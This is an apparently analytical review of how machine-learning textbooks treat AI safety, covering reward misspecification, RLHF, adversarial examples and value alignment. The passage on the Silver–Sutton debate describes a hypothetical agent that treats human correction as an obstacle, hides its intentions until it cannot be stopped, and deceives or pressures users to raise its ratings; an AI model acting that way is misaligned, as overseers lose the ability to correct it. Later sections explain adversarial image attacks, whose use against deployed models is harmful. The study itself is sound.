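The last section of the second edition, 17.6, "The Future of Artificial Intelligence", opens with a page on progress and likely benefits. Sutton and Barto then turn to warnings that AI threatens society and even humanity, and recall a 2000 talk by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI. Simon contrasted Prometheus, who stole fire to benefit mankind, with Pandora, who released perils by opening a box, and urged people to see themselves as designers of the future rather than spectators.

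Sutton and Barto take no position on whether AI threatens humanity, but they discuss reward misspecification as a problem they know from experience. They write that anyone who has worked with reinforcement learning has probably seen a system find unexpected ways to get a lot of reward. Some are good solutions the designer had missed, while others violate considerations the designer never thought about.

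Sutton and Barto's sources are mostly tales of wishes that go wrong. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood. Norbert Wiener, whom Russell and Norvig also quote, used the story of the monkey's paw, a talisman that grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". They also cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for a long modern discussion.

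Designers specify what they want only indirectly when they write a reward, and Sutton and Barto conclude that designers won't know how well an agent will fulfil their wishes until it has finished learning. This is a bigger problem than Sutton and Barto acknowledge, because their book focuses on agents that keep learning as they act, which means designers never have a final version to test before using it.

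Sutton and Barto list several ways to limit the risk, including constraints on behaviour, policies that avoid large losses, and several objectives at once. These methods are in slight tension with the reward hypothesis, since an agent would need no separate constraints if every purpose could be expressed as one number. They are useful in practice because designers often know what limit they want to impose but not how large a penalty to set for breaking it.

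Sutton and Barto also raise the problem of how an agent behaves while it is still learning. It has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they do, and some may cause harm. A common method in the book is to act at random a small fraction of the time. If a robot does this on 1 per cent of its decisions and one of its five possible actions is harmful, exploration alone gives each decision a 0.2 per cent chance of causing harm. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 86 per cent.

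Simulators let agents make such mistakes safely, but Sutton and Barto think simulations are often too inaccurate, especially where results depend on how people behave. They look to control engineering, which has long dealt with aircraft and chemical processes where a mistake can be catastrophic. Engineers model the system carefully, test it extensively, and prove that the controller will remain stable if certain assumptions hold. Sutton and Barto consider adapting these methods to reinforcement learning one of the most pressing areas for research.

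Sutton and Barto end optimistically. They argue that the hazards of reinforcement learning are "not completely different" from ones that engineers have managed before, and that developers have an obligation to follow and extend established practice so that "Prometheus keeps the upper hand". The analogy works well for physical accidents but is weaker for reward misspecification, because a control engineer usually knows what the aircraft should do, and because control theory depends on models that Sutton and Barto have just described as unreliable when people are involved.

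### How many pages

The main text of the second edition has 480 pages.

| Part of the 2018 edition | Pages | Share of main text |
|---|---|---|
| 17.4, "Designing Reward Signals" | at most 4 | 0.8% |
| Safety, within 17.6 | about 3 | 0.6% |
| **Total** | **about 7** | **1.5%** |

The first edition has no dedicated pages. Its table of contents lists no section on safety or the future of AI, and the book ends with case studies such as job scheduling. The 2018 edition's total of seven pages matches the narrower count for Russell and Norvig's fourth edition, but it is generous, because much of section 17.4 is about helping agents learn faster. All seven pages are in the last chapter, well after the ten chapters that Sutton and Barto recommend for a one-semester course, though a footnote to the chess warning directs readers to section 17.4.

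### What the second edition leaves out

Neither section covers learning a reward from people's preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues had people watch pairs of short clips of an agent and choose the better one. A neural network learned a reward from those choices, and the agent trained on that reward. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sutton and Barto describe how hard it is to write down goals for household robots. RLHF addresses this difficulty because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't specify.

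Reward tampering is also missing, although researchers had studied it for years. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed agents that could alter their own inputs and concluded that a reward-maximising agent would do so. Sutton and Barto cite Ring in the same chapter, but for work on prediction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 research agenda, also discussed agents that interfere with their rewards.

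The timing partly excuses the omission of RLHF. A textbook takes years to write, and in 2018 few people could have known that RLHF would become a standard way of training chatbots. But Sutton and Barto did include other work from 2017, with several pages on the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The omission of reward tampering is harder to excuse, since they had come so close to describing it in 1998.

### Steering rewards after 2018

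When their 2024 Turing Award was announced in March 2025, Sutton and Barto criticised AI companies. According to TechSpot, Barto objected to releasing software to millions of people without safeguards, and the two compared the practice to building a bridge and testing it by letting people use it. They were repeating the engineering argument of section 17.6, this time as a complaint that developers have not met the obligation it describes.

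The following month, Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents would reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience rather than from human data. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, describes Silver and Sutton's text as an excerpt from a forthcoming MIT Press book.

If agents are to learn mostly by themselves, someone has to choose their rewards. Silver and Sutton propose to build the reward from measurements of the world and let the user's feedback adjust it. Someone who wants to get fitter might have an agent whose reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user is dissatisfied, the system changes the combination. In symbols, the agent maximises

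*R* = θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ + … + θₖ*x*ₖ

where each *x* is a measurement, and feedback from the user adjusts the weights θ. This resembles the automated search in section 17.4, with the user's satisfaction as the high-level objective. The real proposal allows a neural network in place of the weighted sum.

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on aligning agents of this kind, agreed with much of the forecast but argued that the proposal leaves alignment unsolved. An agent that maximises fitness measurements might use threats to make its user exercise. Changing the weights helps only if some combination is safe to maximise, and Byrnes thinks that none of the available combinations is. He compares the possible rewards to a snake pit, where a sophisticated way of choosing a snake does not help.

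Silver and Sutton can answer that the reward doesn't need to be perfect at the start, because people can correct it as problems appear. In their example, people would notice an agent making too many paperclips and change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Byrnes accepts that such correction works today. When an agent playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points, much like the bicycle, its developers could change the reward or the game. He expects the method to keep working for some time and then fail, because an agent good enough at planning will treat correction as an obstacle and may hide its intentions until nobody can stop it.

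The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can still correct an agent that foresees the correction. Sutton and Barto recognised part of this in 2018, when they called careful reward design essential for agents that people can't easily interrupt. User feedback doesn't solve the problem, because a capable agent could raise its ratings by deceiving or pressuring the user.

Byrnes adds that even a correct reward might not produce the intended goal. An agent chooses plans by its learned estimates of value, which can differ from the reward in new situations. People who have never tried an addictive drug may refuse it because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brains would register it as rewarding. Refusing is good for them, but if an agent behaved this way, its programmer could not predict its aims from its reward function alone. The example also gives some hope about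 tampering, because an agent may value what its reward has taught it to value and so not try to seize the reward signal itself.

One way to reduce the danger is to give the agent a shorter horizon, like Sutton and Barto's myopic agent with a low γ. Other researchers at DeepMind have studied one such method, MONA, because they see long-term strategies that people can't understand as a risk, whereas Silver and Sutton see them as a benefit. Byrnes thinks MONA sacrifices too much capability, so he reluctantly considers long-term goals probably necessary.

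He is most convincing when he demands detail, because Silver and Sutton don't specify a reward function that others could test for loopholes. His claim that every available reward would be dangerous is weaker, because he supports it with examples rather than a proof and thinks a safe reward probably exists. He also limits the argument to agents whose motives come almost entirely from reinforcement learning, and he thinks today's language models get most of their behaviour from human text.

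Sutton replied on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered there. Byrnes had also criticised a talk in which Sutton argued against fearing AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes pointed out that Silver and Sutton reason in detail about what future agents will be able to do, and thought they could reason the same way about what those agents will want.

Sutton has remained optimistic. In a July 2026 keynote reported by 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父*, he called both the hype and the panic about AI excessive, and argued that large language models are limited because they have no goals or rewards. Barto also still promotes reinforcement learning. He told a Beijing audience in June 2026 that it would be central to autonomous, self-improving AI, according to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026).

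In the interview *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), Sutton argued that sharing knowledge openly reduces the risk of misuse. He also wants agents to measure their own learning progress and treat it as an internal reward, as babies do when they tire of one toy and pick up another. He and Barto had listed this among the open problems in 2018. An agent with such a reward would choose many of its own tasks, which makes it harder to predict what it will try. Sutton is also involved in a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, a space for robots sturdy enough to survive months of trial and error. Designers will still have to decide what to reward when the robots leave.

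## Goodfellow and Bishop: robustness as a technical topic

Sutton and Barto's agents go wrong by finding unexpected ways to earn reward. Even a model that only labels images can fail badly when somebody alters its input. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's *Deep Learning* (2016) explains this failure in about two pages of its chapter on regularisation, the set of methods for making a model do better on new data. Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) has no section on it, but his later book with Hugh Bishop, *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* (2024), has a short one. None of the three books has a chapter or numbered section on ethics, misuse, alignment or the dangers of advanced AI.

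### What the contents and indexes show

| Book | Main text | Pages on adversarial examples | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop, 2006 | about 700 pages | none | – |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016 | 710 pages | at most 2 (0.3%) | chapter 7 of 20, on regularisation |
| Bishop and Bishop, 2024 | at most 608 pages | at most 3 (0.5%) | chapter 10 of 20, on image networks |

All of these pages are about reliability. The index of the 2016 book has no entry for ethics, safety, security, privacy, fairness or alignment. It does have one for "risk", but Goodfellow and colleagues use the word in its statistical sense, for a model's expected loss:

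risk = E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output for input *x*, *y* is the correct answer, and *L* is the loss. The average is over the kind of data the model normally receives. An attacker's input isn't a random draw from that data, so a model can have low risk and still fail on almost every input an attacker chooses.

The 2024 book opens with a section called "The Impact of Deep Learning", whose headings are medical diagnosis, protein structure, image synthesis and large language models. Neither RLHF nor reinforcement learning has a heading. A student looking for RLHF would probably try the section on large language models, which is at most five pages long. The section called "Adversarial Training" is in the chapter on generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The material on adversarial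 examples is more than 200 pages earlier, under "Adversarial attacks".

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from Christian Szegedy and colleagues' finding that networks that matched people's accuracy on ordinary test images got nearly 100 per cent of deliberately altered ones wrong, often when a person couldn't see any difference. In the book's example, a network called GoogLeNet labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence after a change too small to see.

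The change comes from the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*)

The gradient ∇*L* has one number for each pixel, showing how the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each pixel's brightness changes by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the panda example, ε is 0.007. Training uses a gradient to adjust the network's weights and lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

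A linear model shows why this works. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot reads door signs by adding up pixel brightnesses, each multiplied by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05. It reads the digit as "3" if the total is positive and "8" if it is negative. For one sign the total is 2, which the robot converts to a confidence of 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88 per cent, that the digit is a 3.

An attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, or 1 per cent of the range from black to white. Darkening the pixels that have positive weights and brightening the others lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per pixel.

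| Pixels | Total change | Score after the attack | Confidence in "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.005 | 1.995 | 88% |
| 1,000 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 10,000 | −5 | −3 | 5% |

With 10,000 pixels, the robot is 95 per cent confident that the sign is an 8. In general, the attacker can shift the score by up to ε‖**w**‖₁, where ‖**w**‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only 0.0005 × √10,000, or 0.05, because most of the changes cancel. This is a hundredth of the attack's effect. A robot can therefore pass every test with a noisy camera and still be easy to fool.

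The table assumes the sign scores 2 at every image size. If the score instead grew with the number of pixels, from 2 at 1,000 pixels to 20 at 10,000, the attack would only lower the larger image's score to 15. A linear model is vulnerable when the evidence for the right answer is weak compared with the sum of the weights' sizes. Having many inputs makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it.

*Explaining and Harnessing* (2014), which Goodfellow co-wrote, used the linear argument to challenge an earlier guess that networks are vulnerable because they are extremely nonlinear. Networks consist mostly of linear parts, and Goodfellow and colleagues report that in some experiments the whole network also behaves in a highly linear way. They note that linear functions have the advantage of being easy to train.

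### Training on altered images

The remedy in the 2016 book is adversarial training. At each step of training, the developer calculates the gradient for an image, makes the altered version *x*′, and trains the network to give both versions the correct label. One simple way is to minimise the average of the two losses:

½*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + ½*L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*)

Adversarial training encourages the network to give the same answer throughout a small region around each training image. Goodfellow and colleagues include the method in a chapter on regularisation because it can also reduce errors on unaltered test images.

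They add that purely linear models cannot resist adversarial examples. Shrinking the weights doesn't help. If the robot's designers halve them all, the sign's score falls from 2 to 1 and the attack's effect from 5 to 2.5, so the robot still reads an 8. But the claim is a little too strong, because a linear model could resist the attack if a single pixel reliably distinguished the two digits. With a weight of 10 on that pixel and none on the others, the score would be 2 and the attack would change it by only 0.1. Real images rarely contain such a pixel, but a network can resist the attack without one, because its output can stay nearly constant around each image and still change quickly between one class and another.

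The method can also use unlabelled images. The developer takes the label the model gives an image, looks for a small change to the image that would alter that label, and trains the model to give the changed image the original label. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the model's label may be wrong. In that case, training makes the model repeat its mistake more consistently.

### What the regularisation framing leaves out

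A student who works through this material learns a precise cause of failure, a formula for its size and a partial remedy, which is more than many longer discussions of AI risk provide. But the material is in a chapter on regularisation, where the main measure of a method is its error on ordinary test data, whereas a security engineer would start by considering what an attacker could do. Goodfellow and colleagues write that adversarial examples have implications for computer security "that are beyond the scope of this chapter", and no other chapter has a section on security.

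The book's section omits a finding that matters a great deal in practice. *Explaining and Harnessing* reports that models with different designs, trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. An attacker can therefore build their own model and use it to prepare images that fool a company's model, without seeing the company's weights. A student who reads only the book's section could reasonably conclude that keeping the weights secret prevents the attack.

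Adversarial training also protects only against the kinds of changes used in training. The book's version uses tiny changes spread over the whole image, so it does not guarantee that a network will correctly read a door sign with a visible sticker on it. Even for tiny changes, training against the fast gradient sign method may not be enough, because the method takes only one step. A network might misread an image halfway along that step but read the one at the end correctly. An attacker who takes several smaller steps could find that halfway image.

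A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless we know the size of the allowed changes and the kind of attack. Szegedy and colleagues' figure of nearly 100 per cent also describes ordinary networks of about 2014, so it isn't an estimate of how often attacks succeed against 2026 models.

### When a model should ask a person

All three books cover another safeguard, letting a model decline to answer. Bishop's 2006 book has less than a page on this "reject option", and the 2024 book has at most two. Goodfellow and colleagues recommend it when a wrong decision could be harmful and a person can sometimes take over.

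Their example is the system that read house numbers from Google's Street View photographs. The developers wanted it to match human accuracy, about 98 per cent, while transcribing 95 per cent of the photographs. At those rates, it would transcribe 950 out of 1,000 photographs, with about 19 mistakes, and leave 50 to people.

The rule for when to ask a person is similar to the robot's calculation in the off-switch game. Suppose a wrong label carries a loss of 100, asking carries a loss of 5, and the model's confidence in its best answer is *p*. Answering has an expected loss of 100(1 − *p*), so the model should ask whenever *p* is below 95 per cent.

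The panda photographs show the weakness of this rule. The model labelled the original photograph correctly with 57.7 per cent confidence, so it would ask a person about it. It labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence, so it would give that answer without asking. The reject option helps when a model is uncertain, but an attacker can make a model confident in a wrong answer. Assistance games have a similar weakness, since a robot that has become certain of a false value also stops asking.

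### Objectives that miss the goal

Goodfellow and colleagues teach the difference between what a model optimises and what its developers want, although their 2016 book has no section on value alignment. They explain that developers usually care about a performance measure *P* but train the model to reduce a different cost function *J*, hoping this will improve *P*. This resembles the difference between a designer's reward *R* and the real value *U*, except that *P* is itself a number that developers have chosen and can often calculate.

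Accuracy can also be a poor choice for the performance measure *P*. For a disease that affects one person in a million, a program that always answers "no disease" is 99.9999 per cent accurate but detects no cases. Goodfellow and colleagues recommend measuring the fraction of real cases the program detects and the fraction of its detections that are correct.

Goodfellow and colleagues' example closest to reward hacking comes one page before the end of the main text. Researchers often score a model of handwritten digits by the probability density it assigns to real images. Many background pixels never change, so the model can predict them almost exactly. Halving the width of its prediction for such a pixel doubles the density there. With 300 such pixels, halving the width for all of them adds 300 × ln 2, or about 208, to the logarithm of the score, although the model has learned nothing more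 about digits. The halvings can continue without limit, so the model can "reap unlimited rewards". They conclude that the field needs better ways to evaluate such models.

Goodfellow and colleagues are less critical of the objectives of recommender systems, which choose advertisements, products and social media posts for users. These systems predict a proxy such as a click, a "like" or time spent on a page. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a recommender learns only from the items it has shown. If a user would click on item A 30 per cent of the time and item B 60 per cent, but the system initially estimates 10 per cent for B, always showing the item with the higher estimate means it will keep showing A and never discover its mistake. This explains the feedback loop well, but the mistake is only a missed click. They don't discuss whether clicks are good for the user, and neither do Sutton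 and Barto in their example of advertising a bank's offers.

### Advanced AI, and Bengio's later position

In the introduction to the 2016 book, Goodfellow and colleagues estimated that the number of artificial neurons in a network had doubled roughly every 2.4 years. They wrote that, without new technology to speed this up, networks would not have as many neurons as a human brain until at least the 2050s. They expected the years ahead to be "full of challenges and opportunities", and by challenges they meant improving deep learning and taking it into new areas.

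A student could easily have read the forecast as a sign that very capable systems were decades away, though Goodfellow and colleagues didn't present it as a date for human-level AI. Neuron counts were already a poor guide to ability. Goodfellow and colleagues report that the networks of the time were smaller than a frog's nervous system, yet had outperformed people at classifying traffic signs.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the three co-authors, has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about advanced AI. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI systems. National CIO Review's *Deep Learning*, a page about the 2024 book, includes his endorsement as LawZero's co-president and scientific director. He recommends the book and expects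 the concepts it teaches to form the basis of further advances towards artificial general intelligence.

The 2016 text doesn't show what Bengio thought about these dangers at the time, since he had two co-authors and the book was about methods. But a student who knows him only from the textbook wouldn't know that he holds these views. Russell, by contrast, put his concerns into the first chapter of his textbook.

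### Should a technical textbook cover wider risks?

The simplest defence of these books is that a book on deep learning has to cover a great deal of mathematics, and students can learn about ethics and policy elsewhere. Experts on neural networks may also have little useful to add about employment law or international treaties, and covering such subjects carelessly could be worse than leaving them out.

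The 2016 book is already broad, though. It has up to seven pages on the neuroscience behind image networks, more than three times the space it gives to adversarial examples. Its intended readers also make the security omission hard to justify. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote partly for software engineers who want to start using deep learning in their products quickly, and they tell readers who only want to build a working system that they can stop after part II. On the book's website, they also describe it as a resource for students and practitioners entering the field. Such readers may well release a model that attackers can target before they take a course on security. Goodfellow also had the expertise to cover the subject, having co-written one of the main papers on it.

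Another defence of leaving out risk is that discussions of it go out of date. The publisher's description of *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* says that because the field is changing rapidly, the book concentrates on ideas "likely to endure the test of time". This is a good reason to leave out the latest incident or draft law, but technical material goes out of date too. The 2016 book has a 46-page chapter on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and recommends them as the default for such data. By 2024, Bishop and Bishop gave them at most three pages and gave a whole chapter to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose has outlasted that recommendation and much else in the 2016 book.

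Some technical books define their scope differently. Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* has a section on ethics in its introduction, starting on page 12.

The boundary between technical content and wider risk is also less clear than the scope argument requires. On Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast about the 2024 book, Christopher Bishop says that people understand these systems very well in one sense, because they built them, but that the systems learn much of what they do from data. If developers don't write a model's behaviour themselves, part of building it is finding out how it behaves under attack or when its objective is wrong.

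Leaving out long discussions of policy or human extinction is therefore easier to justify than leaving out failures of the methods that a book teaches. A page on what attackers know and can change would have fitted directly after the formula for ε‖**w**‖₁, and the unlimited score for blank pixels could have led to a paragraph on reward hacking.

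## Prince's "Understanding Deep Learning": a closing chapter on ethics

Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) teaches many of the same methods as Goodfellow's and Bishop's books, but its last chapter is about ethics. Prince wrote it with Travis LaCroix, a philosopher then at Dalhousie University, and they also posted it separately in 2023 as *Deep Learning and Ethics*. In an interview with RBC Borealis, a bank's AI research group where he used to work, Prince said the idea of writing such a chapter had intimidated him, but his editor at MIT Press had encouraged it. LaCroix essentially wrote the chapter, and Prince reworked it for engineers.

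Chapter 21 takes up 16 of the book's 435 pages of main text, or 3.7 per cent. About two more pages on ethics in the introduction bring the total to 4.1 per cent. Alignment, control and ethics together take up a similar share of Russell and Norvig's fourth edition, 4.3 per cent, but Prince's book has much less on alignment and control.

### What the chapter covers

| Part of chapter 21, in order | Pages (approximate) | Share of chapter |
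|---|---|---|
| Introduction | ¾ | 5% |
| What value alignment is | 1½ | 9% |
| Bias and fairness | 2¼ | 14% |
| Machines that make moral judgements | ¾ | 5% |
| Transparency and explainability | 1½ | 9% |
| Misuse: face recognition, weapons, fraud, privacy | 2 | 13% |
| Side effects: copyright, lost skills, environment, jobs, concentrated power | 2 | 13% |
| Case study | ¾ | 5% |
| Researchers' values and responsibilities, and summary | 3½ | 22% |
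| Problems | 1 | 6% |

LaCroix and Prince begin with a short history of AI ethics. In 2013 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rejected a workshop on fairness for lack of material. They date sustained interest to 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Their account is really a history of fairness research, because Russell and Norvig's textbook had included a section on the risks of AI since 2003.

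LaCroix and Prince then explain that value alignment is hard because people struggle to define their values completely, to encode them as a model's objective, and to make sure the model learns to carry that objective out. Outer alignment is the match between the loss function and the designers' true objective. Inner alignment is whether the trained model behaves as intended even when the loss function is right. They say inner alignment can fail because training stops at a poor solution or uses unrepresentative data. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, whose 2019 paper they cite, had used the term for a narrower worry, that training might produce a model that pursues an objective of its own. Prince's book doesn't discuss that possibility.

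The most mathematical passage is on fairness. A model satisfies a criterion called separation if its prediction *ŷ* doesn't depend on a protected attribute *a*, such as race, once the true label *y* is known:

P(*ŷ* | *y*, *a*) = P(*ŷ* | *y*)

Suppose a model flags patients who need extra care, and *a* is the district they live in. In one district 50 out of 100 patients need it, and in another 20 out of 100. In both, the model flags 80 per cent of those who need care and 20 per cent of those who don't, so it satisfies separation. In the first district it flags 40 patients correctly and 10 wrongly, so a flag is right 80 per cent of the time. In the second it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so a flag is right only half the time. Anyone who thinks a flag should be equally reliable in both districts will call the model unfair. LaCroix and Prince give no example, but they make the general point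 that equally intuitive definitions of fairness can contradict each other, so choosing one is a value judgement.

The pages on misuse and side effects cover many topics briefly, usually with a striking case for each. In 1997 a graduate student identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a supposedly anonymous release by comparing it with public voter rolls. New York's transport authority expanded its face recognition programme despite a reported failure rate of 100 per cent in a trial. LaCroix and Prince also point out that openness makes systems easier to check but also easier to attack or misuse.

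Some of the chapter's numbers need care. The chapter reports that training a language model with 213 million parameters emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is what an average person is responsible for in 57 years. But that estimate, by Emma Strubell and colleagues, covers an automated search through many designs. They estimate that training one such model once emits less than a tenth of a tonne. The chapter also cites a forecast that automation could displace between 10 million and 800 million people by 2030, a range too wide to be of much use to a student.

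The case study is a 2018 paper reporting that a neural network could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. LaCroix and Prince object to its unrepresentative data, its use of photographs from a dating website, and the danger to people in countries that criminalise homosexuality. They add that the model seems to have relied on grooming and presentation, whereas the paper attributed its results to facial structure.

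This leads to their longest argument, that researchers can't keep values out of technical work. A model's output can always be wrong, so accepting it means judging that a wrong acceptance would do less harm than a wrong rejection. One example is the rule for when a model should ask a person, which Goodfellow and Bishop teach as ordinary decision theory. Someone has to decide how much worse a wrong label is than an interruption, for example twenty times worse, and they can't derive that number from data.

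### Starting conversations

LaCroix and Prince write that their aim is "not to provide advice on being more ethical" but to start conversations, though by the end they advise researchers not to overstate what their systems can do, to encourage diversity, and to involve the communities that new technology will affect. They call responsible research a collective action problem, in which the best result requires cooperation that may not be in anyone's individual interest. For example, a laboratory that describes its results modestly may lose attention to one that exaggerates.

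The 13 problems at the end fit the stated aim because they all call for discussion rather than calculation. Two are about alignment. In one, students explain how the phrase "the values of humanity" leaves the alignment problem underspecified. In the other, they adapt Goodhart's law to loss functions. The law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The remaining problems cover topics such as whether the militarisation of AI is inevitable and whether programmers are responsible for later misuse of their code.

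Seven of the problems come with a suggested reading. Problem 21.12 is about the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and its suggested reading is a statement by Timnit Gebru and other critics of the letter. That choice is slightly one-sided, although students can easily find the letter itself.

The chapter also links to two Python notebooks, one on reducing bias and one on explaining a model's decisions. It has no notebook on alignment, which students only discuss. They could have trained a small agent on a bad reward, using the methods in Prince's chapter on reinforcement learning. Chapter 21 also doesn't mention RLHF. It mentions ChatGPT as a tool for writing malware, but not as a product that its developers had tried to align.

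### Delegating a task to a machine

The chapter differs from the other textbooks in its second account of value alignment, which LaCroix adapted from economics. In a principal–agent problem, a principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests may differ. For example, a client who hires a lawyer by the hour can't easily tell whether all the hours were necessary. In the AI version, a person delegates a task to a machine, and problems arise when the objective is misspecified or when one of them has information the other lacks.

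Suppose a hospital uses a model to give places on a care programme to the sickest patients. Its developers have no direct measure of sickness, so they train the model to predict next year's treatment costs. Patient A would score 8 out of 10 for severity but lives far from the hospital, seldom comes in, and will cost €4,000. Patient B would score 5 and will cost €6,000. Even if the model predicts both costs perfectly, it gives B a place ahead of A, because its objective is to predict cost rather than sickness.

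The hospital then pays doctors to score severity, and the developers retrain the model on those scores. The objective is now reasonable, and the model does well on old records. But nobody at the hospital knows that it relies almost entirely on whether a doctor has ordered an urgent scan. When a small clinic without a scanner starts using the model, its patients have no scans on record, so the model rates them all as low risk.

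The chapter includes LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that might have caught this. LIME works on one decision at a time. The hospital would make many slightly altered copies of a patient's record and run the model on each. It would then fit a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. If removing the scan cuts the predicted risk from 90 to 15 per cent and changing the blood pressure hardly affects it, the simple model will depend almost entirely on the scan.

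The example also shows that a bad objective is enough to make the model choose the wrong patient, while missing information is not, since an opaque model can still behave well. The model failed when the clinic's records differed from the hospital's, and the hospital didn't know enough to predict the failure.

### What each definition counts as a failure

The more common definition, which is also Russell and Norvig's, treats alignment as agreement between a machine's objective and what people want. The two definitions give different verdicts on some cases:

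| Case | Agreement between objective and preferences | Delegation to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts cost when the hospital cares about severity | Failure | Failure of the objective |
| The model relies on scans and fails at the clinic | Failure only if "objective" means what the model learned | Failure of information |
| The model always chooses well, but nobody can explain how | No failure | Still a problem, because the hospital can't check |

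The delegation account doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model has goals, and it explains why a hospital should care about opacity before anything goes wrong. But it puts an opaque model that works in the same category as one that harms patients, so it's less useful for deciding which problem to fix first.

LaCroix and Prince treat bias, moral judgement, transparency and explainability as parts of value alignment, which gives the subject about six pages, or 1.4 per cent of the book. The pages that explain alignment itself make up 0.3 per cent. Both figures exclude misuse, because LaCroix and Prince classify it as something that can happen when a system works correctly.

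The delegation account partly fits very capable systems. A more capable machine would find more loopholes in a bad objective, and its work would be harder for people to check. But a client can normally dismiss a lawyer, and a court can enforce their contract. A machine that can prevent people from switching it off falls outside the arrangement that the economic models describe. The off-switch game addresses this possibility directly, but chapter 21 does not discuss it.

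*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* tries to take the economics further by using that literature to assess how plausible particular risk scenarios are. Economists already have a measure, "agency rents", of how much the principal loses from a failure. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a scenario described by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is essentially an agency problem. The proposal depends on whether the economic models capture the relevant features of such scenarios, and there is good reason to doubt that they do when the agent is a machine that nobody can dismiss.

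### Existential risk is in chapter 1

Chapter 21 doesn't discuss existential risk or superintelligence. The closest it comes is the problem about the pause letter. A student who reads only this chapter could reasonably conclude that the value alignment problem has little to do with losing control of machines.

Prince discusses existential risk in the introduction, as the last of five concerns, after bias, explainability, weapons and concentrated power. In a single paragraph, he compares AI with nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics, and urges great caution about building systems more capable than people. He writes that at best such systems will put vast power in their owners' hands, and at worst people will be unable to control them or "even understand" their motives. He states this as his own view, whereas Russell and Norvig in 2020 attributed concern about superintelligence to other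 researchers.

The paragraph has no argument for how people might lose control, though, and Prince doesn't connect it to the account of misspecified objectives 400 pages later. He also writes that the concerns in this section are not speculative, because AI already has many ethically dubious uses. Those uses are good evidence about bias and surveillance, but they don't show that people could lose control of a superhuman machine.

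Prince's advice in the introduction is blunter than anything in chapter 21. He says professors should raise ethical issues with their students, students should lobby for this if their courses leave it out, and employees should try to change a bad employer's values or leave.

### LaCroix's book and its critics

LaCroix (2025) develops the delegation account, which he calls the structural definition, in the 354-page *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*. He adds a third "axis", principals, to objectives and information, because a system usually affects several groups of people who want different things. The hospital's model might serve the managers who bought it and still be bad for patients. He covers superintelligence, existential risk and the control problem in an appendix.

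The placement in an appendix is deliberate. In an interview, Durham University's *New book delves into the ethical dilemmas of using AI* (2025), LaCroix said that value alignment is urgent because a handful of very powerful actors develop and deploy AI, not because of hypothetical threats from superintelligence. He also expects the risk of misalignment to grow as systems get larger. This is in slight tension with leaving the most capable systems to an appendix, although his point is that the problems start well before systems become that capable.

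The most detailed response is *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (Nyrup, 2026), by a philosopher who, like LaCroix, has taught ethics to computer science students. Nyrup fully accepts the objectives axis because it replaces vague talk of aligned values with a definite class of problems about proxies. Nyrup also agrees that many disputes in AI ethics share a source in people delegating tasks to machines, and calls this a crucial insight.

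Nyrup is less convinced that the analogy holds for information. In economics the agent usually knows more than the principal about its own behaviour and abilities, as the lawyer does about the hours. An AI system may have no such knowledge of itself, so the comparison risks treating it too much like a person. This objection is strong for the care-programme model, which isn't hiding anything about the scans, but it would be weaker for a machine that understood its own aims and could conceal them. The economic analogy may therefore fit best in the cases that LaCroix put in the appendix.

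Nyrup accepts examples of principals such as a platform's owners and users, who rely on the same system but are not served equally well. Nyrup objects to including people who never use the system, and imagines a child killed in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Her death is a grave injustice, partly because she had no share in delegating anything, so calling it a delegation problem seems to miss what was wrong.

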